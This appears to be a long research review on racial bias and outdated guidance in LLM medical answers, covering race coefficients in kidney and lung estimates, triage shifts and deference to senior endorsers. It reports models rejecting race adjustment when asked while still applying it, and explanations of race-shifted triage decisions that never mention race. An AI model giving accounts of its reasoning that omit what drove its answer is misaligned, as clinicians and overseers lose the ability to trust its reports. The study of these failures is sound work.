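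The other rows show that none of the models consistently applied a published equation. In both CKD-EPI equations, a woman with a creatinine above 0.9 gets an eGFR about 25% lower than a man of the same age and creatinine, but the difference in GPT-4's formula is only about 9%. The female-sex term doesn't account for the whole difference in the CKD-EPI equations, because they also divide creatinine by a smaller number for women. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also generally overestimated eGFR, with average answers of 112 and 109, compared with 93 and 97 for the two CKD-EPI equations. All three models tended to repeat certain values.

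Some individual answers do match a formula exactly. Han and colleagues print three example answers for the 58-year-old woman: 81.53, 85.35 and 81.27. The 2021 equation gives 85.35 for her, and the 2009 equation gives 81.27 with its age factor rounded to 0.993. Two matches to the second decimal place are unlikely to be a coincidence. It seems that both equations were available to the models and that the same question could bring out either.

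### How wrong were the kidney estimates?

The example of the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4 shows what these formulas would mean for a patient. The models' figures come from the fitted formulas, so a model's actual answer could differ noticeably from them.

| Source of estimate | If White | If Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 18.4 | 21.4 |
| 2021 equation | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 | 23.6 | 27.2 |
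| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.8 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.5 | 15.6 |

Estimates from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would put him above the transplant threshold of 20 whatever his race, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's would put him well below it. For this man, the choice of model matters more than the race coefficient. The coefficient still adds an error that is always in the same direction for Black patients, but a model without one can be badly wrong for everyone.

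Han and colleagues treat any coefficient other than 1 as bias. That is reasonable for their question, because "eGFR" means the output of the standard equation, and the American standard has not used race since 2021. But for predicting measured GFR, the best coefficient for a creatinine equation was 1.128 in the American cohort that Hsu and colleagues studied. Compared with that figure, GPT-4's coefficient was only slightly too high and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was too low, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was wrong by either standard.

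### Lung function

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment for lung tests, giving the models each person's age, sex, height and race. They fitted separate formulas for men and women, in which race adds or subtracts a fixed volume. The table shows how many litres lower the estimates were for Black people.

| Estimate | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume (FVC), men | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
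| Total volume (FVC), women | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| First second (FEV1), men | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| First second (FEV1), women | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Peak flow, a third measure, was also lower for Black people in every model. For a 56-year-old man 172.6 centimetres tall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's formula gives a total volume of about 4.1 litres if he is White and 3.6 if he is Black. This reduction of about 11% is close to the traditional correction.

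Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost no race coefficient for kidneys but a clear one for lungs, so a developer who wants to know whether a model adjusts for race has to test each equation separately.

GPT-4's lung figures are inconsistent with each other. It subtracted 0.26 litres from the volume Black men exhale in the first second but almost nothing from the total they exhale. For the same 56-year-old, this lowers the ratio of the two from about 0.76 to 0.70, although Hankinson and colleagues found little racial difference in that ratio. No standard correction would produce this pattern. GPT-4 had apparently learned that Black people's lungs are supposed to be smaller, without learning a consistent formula for the difference.

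These lung estimates are also harder to call wrong. The prompt asked for a person's lung volume, not the standard a doctor should compare it with, and Black Americans' lung volumes are lower on average. An estimate that reflects this may be a fair prediction, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to define what is healthy.

### Why a model's statements and its numbers can disagree

A model may reject race adjustment when asked about it and still apply it in its estimates, most likely because no single stored opinion on race coefficients determines both outputs. The model predicts text that suits each prompt, and training on prediction does not force the two outputs to agree. A question about race in medicine resembles recent articles on the reform, most of which support it, and post-training probably rewards the same answer. A line with a patient's age, race and creatinine resembles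 case reports and worked examples, many of them from the years when the coefficient was standard.

Han's prompt also prevented the models from showing their working. A model that writes out its formula before answering may identify the formula as outdated, and the reader can at least see which formula it used.

Other research has found the same kind of gap. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Bai and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 mostly refused to agree with stereotypes but showed bias in indirect tests, most severely about race. Larger models tended to show more of this bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared questions that name a social group with questions that only hint at it. When a question did not give enough information to answer it, all eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) were more biased when the group was only hinted at.

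Instructing models to use accurate racial distributions doesn't reliably work either. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) asked five models to invent patients with ten diseases, following the real racial distribution of each disease and avoiding stereotypes. All five missed the distribution for all ten diseases. Stereotypes may not be the only cause, since a model that writes one patient at a time and always picks the most common group would also miss it.

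None of these studies both asked a model whether doctors should adjust estimated kidney function (eGFR) for race and tested whether the model makes that adjustment itself. Han and colleagues did not ask their three models the question, so it remains a well-supported guess that the same model would answer no and still make the adjustment.

### What an implicit coefficient cannot show

The regression estimates how much a word changes a model's answers, but it can't show where the model learned the adjustment. Each coefficient is an average over thousands of answers, and different patterns of answers can produce the same average. GPT-4's coefficient of 1.153 is close to the 2009 equation's 1.159, but this doesn't prove that GPT-4 memorized that equation. It could have used the 2009 coefficient nearly every time, or the MDRD coefficient about three times in four. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1.008 could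 reflect a tiny adjustment for every Black patient, or the full 2009 coefficient for about one in twenty.

The margins of error are very narrow (1.224 to 1.230 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but they reflect only the scatter among answers to one prompt. Rewording the prompt or letting the model reason first might change the coefficient by much more. Han and colleagues also warn that failing to find a bias does not prove there is none, because the researcher may have left out the variable that matters.

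A test like this would miss some associations. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. In hospital discharge summaries, the feature for African American ethnicity was also active on words about prison, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. Such an association could affect how a model describes a patient without changing any GFR estimate.

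### Are newer models different?

The three models in Han's experiment date from 2023 and 2024. The version of GPT-4 it tested came out less than two years after the societies recommended the race-free equation, so much of its training text must have been written before that recommendation. No one appears to have published the same test on 2026 models, so the coefficients in the table may not apply to them.

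Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* describes a related study of 36,000 invented patient cases. GPT-4 had misrepresented the racial make-up of 67% of conditions. The figure was 78% for o3-mini and 89% for DeepSeek-R1, two newer models that reason before answering. These percentages fit six, seven and eight conditions out of nine, so the models may differ by only one or two conditions.

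Young and Matthews found more encouraging results in 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the models pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, or in a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference, though the results were less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. Because the study tested treatment decisions, a model could treat pain equally and still reproduce a race-adjusted kidney formula from 2009.

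Models increasingly calculate by writing and running a short program, which changes what testers should look for. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,100 medical calculations. When Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, had to recall the formula, find the values in the patient's notes and run its own program, it got 45% right. Given the correct formula and values, it got 91% right. A program makes the arithmetic exact and any race coefficient visible in the code, but the answer will still be outdated if the formula is.

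### A word that changes triage

A model can also respond to a patient's race when no equation is involved. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, took 120 real emergency cases and changed one word, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". Teams of five copies of the same model then rated each case's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and passed their views to a final step that made the decision. Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models, each with four ways of organizing the discussion.

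In all 20 combinations, the Black version of the patient got more urgent care on average. The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. Models often give different answers to the same question, so some of the individual differences must be noise, but noise would favor each version about equally often. When single copies of Llama gave the two versions different levels, they rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the White version 11 times.

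Discussion did not remove the gap, because the copies shared the same tendency. In one case, about a man with a fever after a medical procedure, all five copies put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Telling the final step to ignore race, or hiding race from it, made almost no difference because the earlier answers already contained the gap. Telling every copy to guard against bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

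Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their answers. The team's decision differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

The triage shift is a different problem from repeating an old equation. The kidney coefficient has a known value and a published source, and expert bodies endorsed it and later withdrew it. The triage scale has no term for race, so the models were not following outdated guidance, and there is no rule to withdraw. The triage shift also moves Black patients ahead of others with the same symptoms, whereas the kidney coefficient made them look healthier and could delay their care. Teaching a model the 2021 equation could correct its GFR estimates but would probably not change its triage decisions. Leaving race out of the case description closed the triage gap with almost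 no change in accuracy.

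## Why do models repeat guidance that has been withdrawn?

Models repeat withdrawn guidance largely because pretraining teaches them how often each answer follows a question, and a new answer can take years to outnumber an old one. Models can also learn the race coefficient without any text mentioning it, if developers train them on patient records and use the old equation to calculate the target answers.

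### How old text outweighs new text

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next in the text. This penalty does not depend on whether the text is true or still in force.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 documents that state the standard kidney equation in the same words up to the formula. In 9,000 of them it is the 2009 equation with its race coefficient, and in 1,000 it is the race-free equation of 2021. If the model gives the old equation a probability of q and the new one 1 − q, its average penalty is:

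−0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.33 when q is 0.9 and 0.47 when q is 0.99. It is lowest at exactly 0.9, so training pushes the model towards the ratio in its training text. If the software draws answers at random according to these probabilities, users get the old equation nine times in ten. If it always picks the most probable answer, they get the old equation every time, and the 1,000 newer documents have no visible effect.

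A date in the question can change this, provided the documents carry dates too. Suppose the same 10,000 documents divide up as follows.

| Year of document | Old equation | New equation | Share with new equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | 7,800 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021–2022 | 900 | 300 | 25% |
| 2023–2026 | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| All years | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

A model that has learned the link between dates and equations would give the new equation a probability of 70% when the question includes "in 2024", but only 10% when it has no date. Adding the date would therefore make software that always picks the most probable answer switch from the old equation to the new one. However, many calculator pages have no date, so a model can't learn the link from them.

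*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. Frequency alone doesn't determine what a model says, because models also generalize from related text, and developers filter documents, give some sources more weight and adjust the answers in post-training.

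Training may not filter out errors that fit together as well as true statements do. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, somewhat more than the 50% expected from its frequency. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got about 49%, so the model did not filter them out. Models rated the false answer as more probable in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

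The race coefficient resembles the consistent rule, because thousands of pages gave the same 1.159. A misprint on one page is closer to a random error, which a model is more likely to ignore. However, the models tested were very small and did school mathematics, and one consistent rule of a different kind did lose a little ground to the correct answers.

### Why recent training data contain old text

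Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting its training text. *Dated Data* (2024) showed that this date can be misleading. Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they predicted the 2019 versions best.

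Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Both causes apply to medical calculators. If ten websites copied the 2009 equation, each with its own header and advertisements, a collection made in 2024 could contain all ten copies. That is why the invented table above includes 300 recent documents that still give the old equation.

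Training on new text also seldom erases what a model learned from old text. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. They then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer to open questions. But when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new. The models had never seen a sentence saying that the old answer no longer held.

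The withdrawal of the old kidney equation is better documented than most, since many articles say outright that the equation should no longer be used. But a new calculator page shows only the 2021 formula. A model could therefore learn to produce the new equation and still answer yes when a doctor asks whether 1.159 is the right multiplier for a Black patient.

### Does a date in the question help?

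Models learn roughly when the present is from their training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test in which models continued the phrase "In [year] there" for years from 1950 to 2050. On average, their verbs switched from past to future tense within 0.85 years of the end of their training data. But a model that gets its tenses right can still give an old equation.

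In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a company replacing its chief executive. In cases where a model favoured the former holder by default but could produce the new one, adding a date to the question brought out the newer name 61 to 81% of the time. These cases were only 4 to 10% of the changes for which a model could produce the newer name. The researchers had also selected them partly because a dated question worked, so the success rate does not apply to outdated answers in general.

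Telling a model when the old advice stopped applying seems to help more than giving dates alone. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) describes an experiment with 50 real reversals, in which models read an old recommendation and then answered a question dated either before or after its withdrawal. The dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also gave the date on which the recommendation had lapsed, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the layout. Smaller models improved less. On this evidence, an old guideline marked "replaced on 23 September 2021" would be much more useful to a model than one marked only "2012".

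### How a model can learn the coefficient from its labels

Hospitals also use prediction models, which take a patient's data and return a risk or a category. Developers train them on past records that already contain the correct answer, called the label. Suppose a developer uses records from 2010 to 2020 to train a model to recognize stage 3 kidney disease or worse, meaning an eGFR below 60. The laboratory computed the eGFR in those records with the 2009 equation.

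Under that equation, a 60-year-old man's eGFR drops below 60 at a creatinine of just under 1.3 if his record does not describe him as Black, and at about 1.45 if it does. At a creatinine of 1.36, his eGFR is 56 in the first case and 65 in the second, so he is labeled "stage 3 or worse" only in the first. A model given creatinine, age, sex and race can match these labels only by setting the creatinine boundary 13% higher for Black patients. A model that does this has learned the race coefficient without any text about race, muscle or equations.

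Removing race from the inputs solves only part of the problem. If 30% of the 60-year-old men with a creatinine of 1.36 are Black, a model that isn't given race would give every man in that group a 70% chance of having the label. If the records also contain something correlated with race, such as a postal code, the model can use it to predict which men had the higher boundary.

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of training, but this would not reveal the error either, because the laboratory computed the labels in those records with the same equation. A model that reproduces the race coefficient would score higher than one that applies the 2021 equation correctly.

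A test with an outdated answer key can make a model look worse after it learns current guidance. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung-cancer cases marked by current standards, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on an older set of lung-cancer questions whose answer key was largely out of date.

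Developers can easily correct kidney-stage labels by recomputing them from the creatinine values that most records still contain, but they cannot recompute doctors' past decisions. For example, if a model learns to predict which patients doctors will refer to a kidney specialist, its labels come from doctors who were looking at race-adjusted numbers.

Language models can also inherit the coefficient this way, because developers sometimes train new models on older models' answers. GPT-4's kidney estimates had an implicit coefficient of 1.153, and a model trained to imitate them would probably acquire a similar one.

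No one appears to have trained a model on race-adjusted kidney stages and measured what it learned, so the case for this second route rests on how such training works. The closest experiment is another of Krestnikov's, in which a visible digit in each problem determined the wrong answer paired with it, much as the race field determines the multiplier. Models with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 43% of the probability, compared with 55% when the errors were random. That fits the idea that models learn an error more readily when something in the input predicts it, though the models may just have become less certain of the correct answers.

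### How often is medical advice from models outdated?

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built the test in *Facts Fade Fast* from Cochrane reviews, which summarize the research on a medical question and are updated as new studies appear. They had a small OpenAI model turn each abstract published from 2000 to January 2024 into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. This gave 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 topics more than once, and for 512 of them the verdict had changed. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the review supported a small benefit. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 verdicts.

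Eight models answered the questions from memory. On the 512 changed topics, they gave the outdated verdict from 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. Vladika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized old findings, but blind guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. The result is better evidence that the models knew little about these topics than that they remembered the old answers. The trend over time is more informative. In the full set, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and a cutoff in 2023 cannot explain a decline that began years before it.

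Vladika and colleagues also looked for the reviews in the training data of OLMo 2, which its developers have published. They searched about three trillion tokens (words and parts of words) for the title of every review. Older reviews' titles tended to appear more often, because other writers had had longer to cite them. This is direct evidence that old findings take up more of the training text. It is weaker evidence that they cause outdated answers, since OLMo 2 gave the fewest outdated verdicts of the eight models and matched the new verdicts slightly better than the old ones. The counts were also grouped by year of publication, so we can't tell from them whether the most-cited old reviews were the ones that misled the model.

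In 2025, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* found a much sharper effect of the cutoff. It tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions about COVID-19 treatment advice that the Infectious Diseases Society of America had changed between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the June 2023 version, did much worse than the later models GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored over 90%. The study attributes the difference to the age of the training data, but the later models were also more capable in general, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

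Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, covered many more specialties. They collected successive versions of guidelines from the same organizations and wrote TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 questions about the differences. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-4.1 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 17%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 55% and 25%.

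So models do not always favor older text. Some of the "current" guidelines in the test date from as early as 2008, and people have had many years to write about them. If models favor the advice that appears most often, they should do worst on recent changes and improve as the new advice spreads. Guan and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with accuracy declining gradually as the newest guideline became more recent and no sudden drop at the cutoff. The COVID-19 advice may have looked different because people wrote so much about it so quickly.

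Ahmed and colleagues found the same lag when they tested twelve models on 87 medical reversals. All twelve scored at or near the maximum on long-settled reversals, but on recent ones accuracy was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may have been harder for other reasons, but better models seem to reduce the problem without eliminating it.

Guan and colleagues also asked models about the past, such as what a guideline said in a given year. Accuracy on these questions was only 25 to 54% of the accuracy on current ones. A likely reason is that the models often ignored the year in the question and gave the current answer. A simple preference for old text would not easily explain this result. The researchers also asked whether a model agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from one to the other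 at the right time in under 4% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78%. Such errors matter when people use old records. For example, transplant hospital staff looking for past eGFR results that qualified for waiting-time credit had to know which equation a laboratory had used at the time.

### Agreeing with both versions

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. They took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory version of each, for example with a different age limit or blood-sugar threshold. They used a language model to write each version, original and contradictory, into 11 short patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Seven models then had to endorse or reject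 the advice in each scenario.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Models often endorsed both versions of a recommendation. Even Ministral-8B, the most consistent model, endorsed both in 34% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones.

Wu and colleagues call the altered versions "pseudo-outdated" because no organization ever issued them. A model could not have memorized them from an old guideline, so the high endorsement rates probably reflect a tendency to agree with plausible medical statements. A model that accepts an invented threshold would probably also accept a real one from 2009 that has since been withdrawn. Davidson and colleagues found much the same tendency with facts they had replaced.

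### Do search and retraining solve the problem?

One possible remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first search result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Scores on the changed topics rose by 3 to 16 points, but the highest score was still 42 out of 100.

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 more elaborate search tools, which let the models run their own searches in several steps. The table shows the share of correct answers. The models' starting scores are higher here than in the main test.

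| Model and search tool | Current guideline | Past guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The tools helped most with questions about the past, but two of the four combinations slightly lowered accuracy on current guidelines. In one failure the researchers examined, the software found the right guideline, but a web search also returned documents that conflicted with it. Retrieval draws on the same web as pretraining, so it can return old advice as well as new, and models often follow whatever document they are given.

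Wu and colleagues avoided that problem by retrieving only from a list of the 195 current recommendations. Models then endorsed current advice more often, but two of them became worse at rejecting the altered versions. For Llama-3-8B, the share of pairs in which it endorsed both versions rose from 45% to 70%. The team also tried preference tuning, a form of post-training that shows a model a better and a worse response and makes the better one more likely. Tuning alone lowered Llama's share only from 45% to 43%, but tuning and retrieval together lowered it to 26%. For Ministral-8B, the combination lowered the share from 34% to 10%. These gains are probably larger than a hospital could expect, because the researchers tuned the models on the same 195 pairs that the scenarios tested.

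Changing a model's memory can also damage its other abilities. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on a model with four billion parameters, using 1,992 cancer-staging cases. Retrieval raised the model's accuracy from 57.6% to about 60%. The better of two knowledge-editing methods, which alter a model's stored facts directly, raised it to 63.8% but lowered the model's score on a general test of clinical conversations from 0.247 to 0.099. Ordinary further training worked best when each exercise put several similar cases next to one shared list of possible answers. Accuracy then reached 64.8%, and the general score rose slightly.

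Training can also teach a model to distinguish old facts from new ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a version of preference tuning that raised the share of correct answers about a stated past period from 78% to 95%. Those answers concerned general facts. Medical recommendations are harder because a revision often changes one condition and leaves the rest in place.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, found that models often fail to convey updated guidance in full even when the prompt contains it. For each of 1,709 real revisions, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions but included everything that had changed in only 77.9% of its answers. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300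 answers, mostly from the small model Qwen3-4B, and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong.

Few of these failures involved repeating the old advice. Outdated content remained in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers, and in 4.3% when the model was told to prioritize the new evidence. More often the model left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. It did worst when one recommendation had completely replaced another. It noticed 94.5% of those changes but fully applied only 41.1%. Hospitals made a similar partial update when they dropped the race coefficient but kept the rest of the 2009 equation.

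### Outdated answers and answers that are wrong while official

An answer is outdated if a newer official one has replaced it. An answer can also be wrong while it is still official, and then there is no newer guideline to check it against. On 22 September 2021 the 2009 equation was still the standard in the United States, and the next day it was outdated. Even while it was the standard, its coefficient made estimates worse for most of the African patients in whom researchers had tested it.

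TempoMed-Bench and the COVID-19 comparison measure only outdated answers, because each compares an official recommendation with the one that replaced it. Wu and colleagues measured whether models reject statements that contradict current guidance, assuming the guidance was right. The study by Vladika and colleagues is a partial exception because it uses Cochrane reviews, which are not official guidance and can change their verdict years before a specialist society changes its advice. Official advice may therefore have been wrong for a time on some of the 512 topics where the verdict changed, but the researchers did not record what guidelines said.

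All four treat the newest document as the correct answer. A test built this way in 2019 would have marked a model right for recommending the race coefficient for a patient in Kinshasa and wrong for advising against it. Better retrieval would not have helped that patient either, because the newest guideline available still recommended the coefficient.

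## Does deference to authoritative sources entrench errors?

Deferring to experts is usually sensible for a language model, which cannot measure anyone's kidney function itself. On most medical questions, specialist societies are more likely to be right than someone who ignores them. But a model that defers to experts also repeats their mistakes, and a mistake that many sources share can look well supported. If experts start relying on what models write, the mistake may become even harder to remove.

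### When does agreement count as evidence?

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He suggests that track records may be the best of these, because novices can later check some claims that only experts can assess at first. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check an expert's prediction by watching the sky that day.

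Most doctors could not judge the race coefficient by its track record, because clinics seldom measured GFR. Few had the time or training to assess the regression behind it. They had to rely on experts' credentials and on agreement among experts, both of which favoured the coefficient.

Goldman uses probability to show when agreement helps. Suppose a medical society endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Its endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true. If a second society also endorses the claim, the odds are multiplied again, by this ratio:

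(chance that it endorses a true claim the first society endorsed) ÷ (chance that it endorses a false claim the first society endorsed)

If the second society is equally good and judges independently, the ratio is again 2. Starting from even odds, five such societies raise the probability that the claim is true to 97%. But if the other four copy the first, each of their ratios is 1, and the probability stays at 67%. A society that follows the first only 80% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

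A second society can add evidence without collecting its own data by checking the first society's reasoning for flaws. Suppose it then endorses 95% of the first society's true claims and 76% of its false ones. A true claim is then 1.25 times as likely to be endorsed as a false one, so an endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 67% to 71%.

Another philosopher, Zach Barnett, proposes a related test, which is whether one could have predicted the agreement. If twenty thinkers were certain to agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one thinker's belief. By this test, a calculator page that prints a guideline's formula adds almost no evidence for the formula, because nobody would expect the page to print a different one.

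In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2023) objects that Goldman's principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for instance, if followers choose their leaders well. If a medical society adopts another group's guidelines because that group has usually been right, its endorsement is some evidence that the group is reliable, even if the society never examines a particular recommendation. But such an endorsement would not have revealed how thin the evidence on muscle mass was.

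### How much are fifty sources worth?

The effect of copying is easy to calculate when sources give numbers. Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity, such as the race coefficient, and each estimate has an error with variance *s*². The errors of any two sources have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the sum of the estimates has two parts. Each of the *n* sources contributes its own variance, *s*². Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different sources contributes a covariance, *r* × *s*². Averaging means dividing the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*²:

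variance of the average = [*n* × *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is *s*² ÷ *n*, so fifty sources carry fifty times the weight of one. If *r* is 0.3, the variance for fifty sources is *s*² × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 50), or 0.314 *s*², which is close to the 0.333 *s*² that three independent sources would give. Adding more sources barely reduces the variance, because the first term, *r*, does not shrink as *n* grows.

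The table shows how many independent sources would be as accurate as a given number of correlated ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 sources | 50 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who believes that fifty sources err independently will expect averaging them to cut the typical error to about a seventh of a single source's. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will still have more than half of a single source's typical error.

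*Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and suggests that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. However, experts can also agree because they are right, so the formula should use the correlation between their errors, which may be lower than the correlation between their judgements.

When guidelines all copy a number from one study, they also copy its error. If the study's coefficient is 0.08 too high, the average of fifty guidelines that copy it is also 0.08 too high. This is roughly what happened with the MDRD equation's coefficient of 1.212. The 2009 equation was better evidence than another copy, but it reused the MDRD patients, so it was not a fully independent check.

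For a patient in Kinshasa, one study that measured GFR there is better evidence than any number of pages that repeat an American coefficient. Citations can show a model that many articles rely on one study, but calculator pages often have no citations.

### Do models defer to rank?

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether a wrong answer becomes more persuasive when a more senior person endorses it. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying that a certain person thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The line never gave a reason, and the endorsed answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

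The clearest results came from testing a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model got 54.3% right. The table shows its score with each endorsement.

| Who endorsed the answer | Endorsed answer was right | Endorsed answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
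| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The physician's wrong answers lowered the model's score by 35.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the first-year student's. They also made the model more confident. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible answers, fell by 0.261, whereas wrong answers from junior people raised it. The model also did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, which suggests that it treated the student's support as a reason to doubt the answer.

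Deferring to the physician would still be a good policy in ordinary use. If the physician is right with probability *p*, the model's expected score is 18.7% + 73.7% × *p*. That exceeds the 54.3% the model scores alone whenever physicians are right more than about 48% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the model's score rises to 85%. But the model also repeats most of their errors, including some on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

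Other models generally showed the same pattern, with some exceptions. Qwen-2.5-14B did better on MedQA when a student or the resident endorsed a wrong answer than with no endorsement. Phi-4 scored only 27% without a hint, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so we can learn little about deference from its results. The method may explain some of these oddities. Mammen and colleagues read off the probability of each answer letter instead of asking the models to write an answer. The reasoning models therefore seem to have had no chance to reason before answering, and they might resist a bad endorsement better if they did.

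Mammen and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect by comparing the models' internal activity on correct answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style. Neither set of answers mentioned anyone's rank. When they subtracted the difference while a model was answering, the physician's wrong endorsements misled it less. The models therefore seem to represent a person's title and an expert's writing style in related ways. If so, a confident, technical guideline might sway a model even without a famous name on it.

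### Does a source persuade models more than a user?

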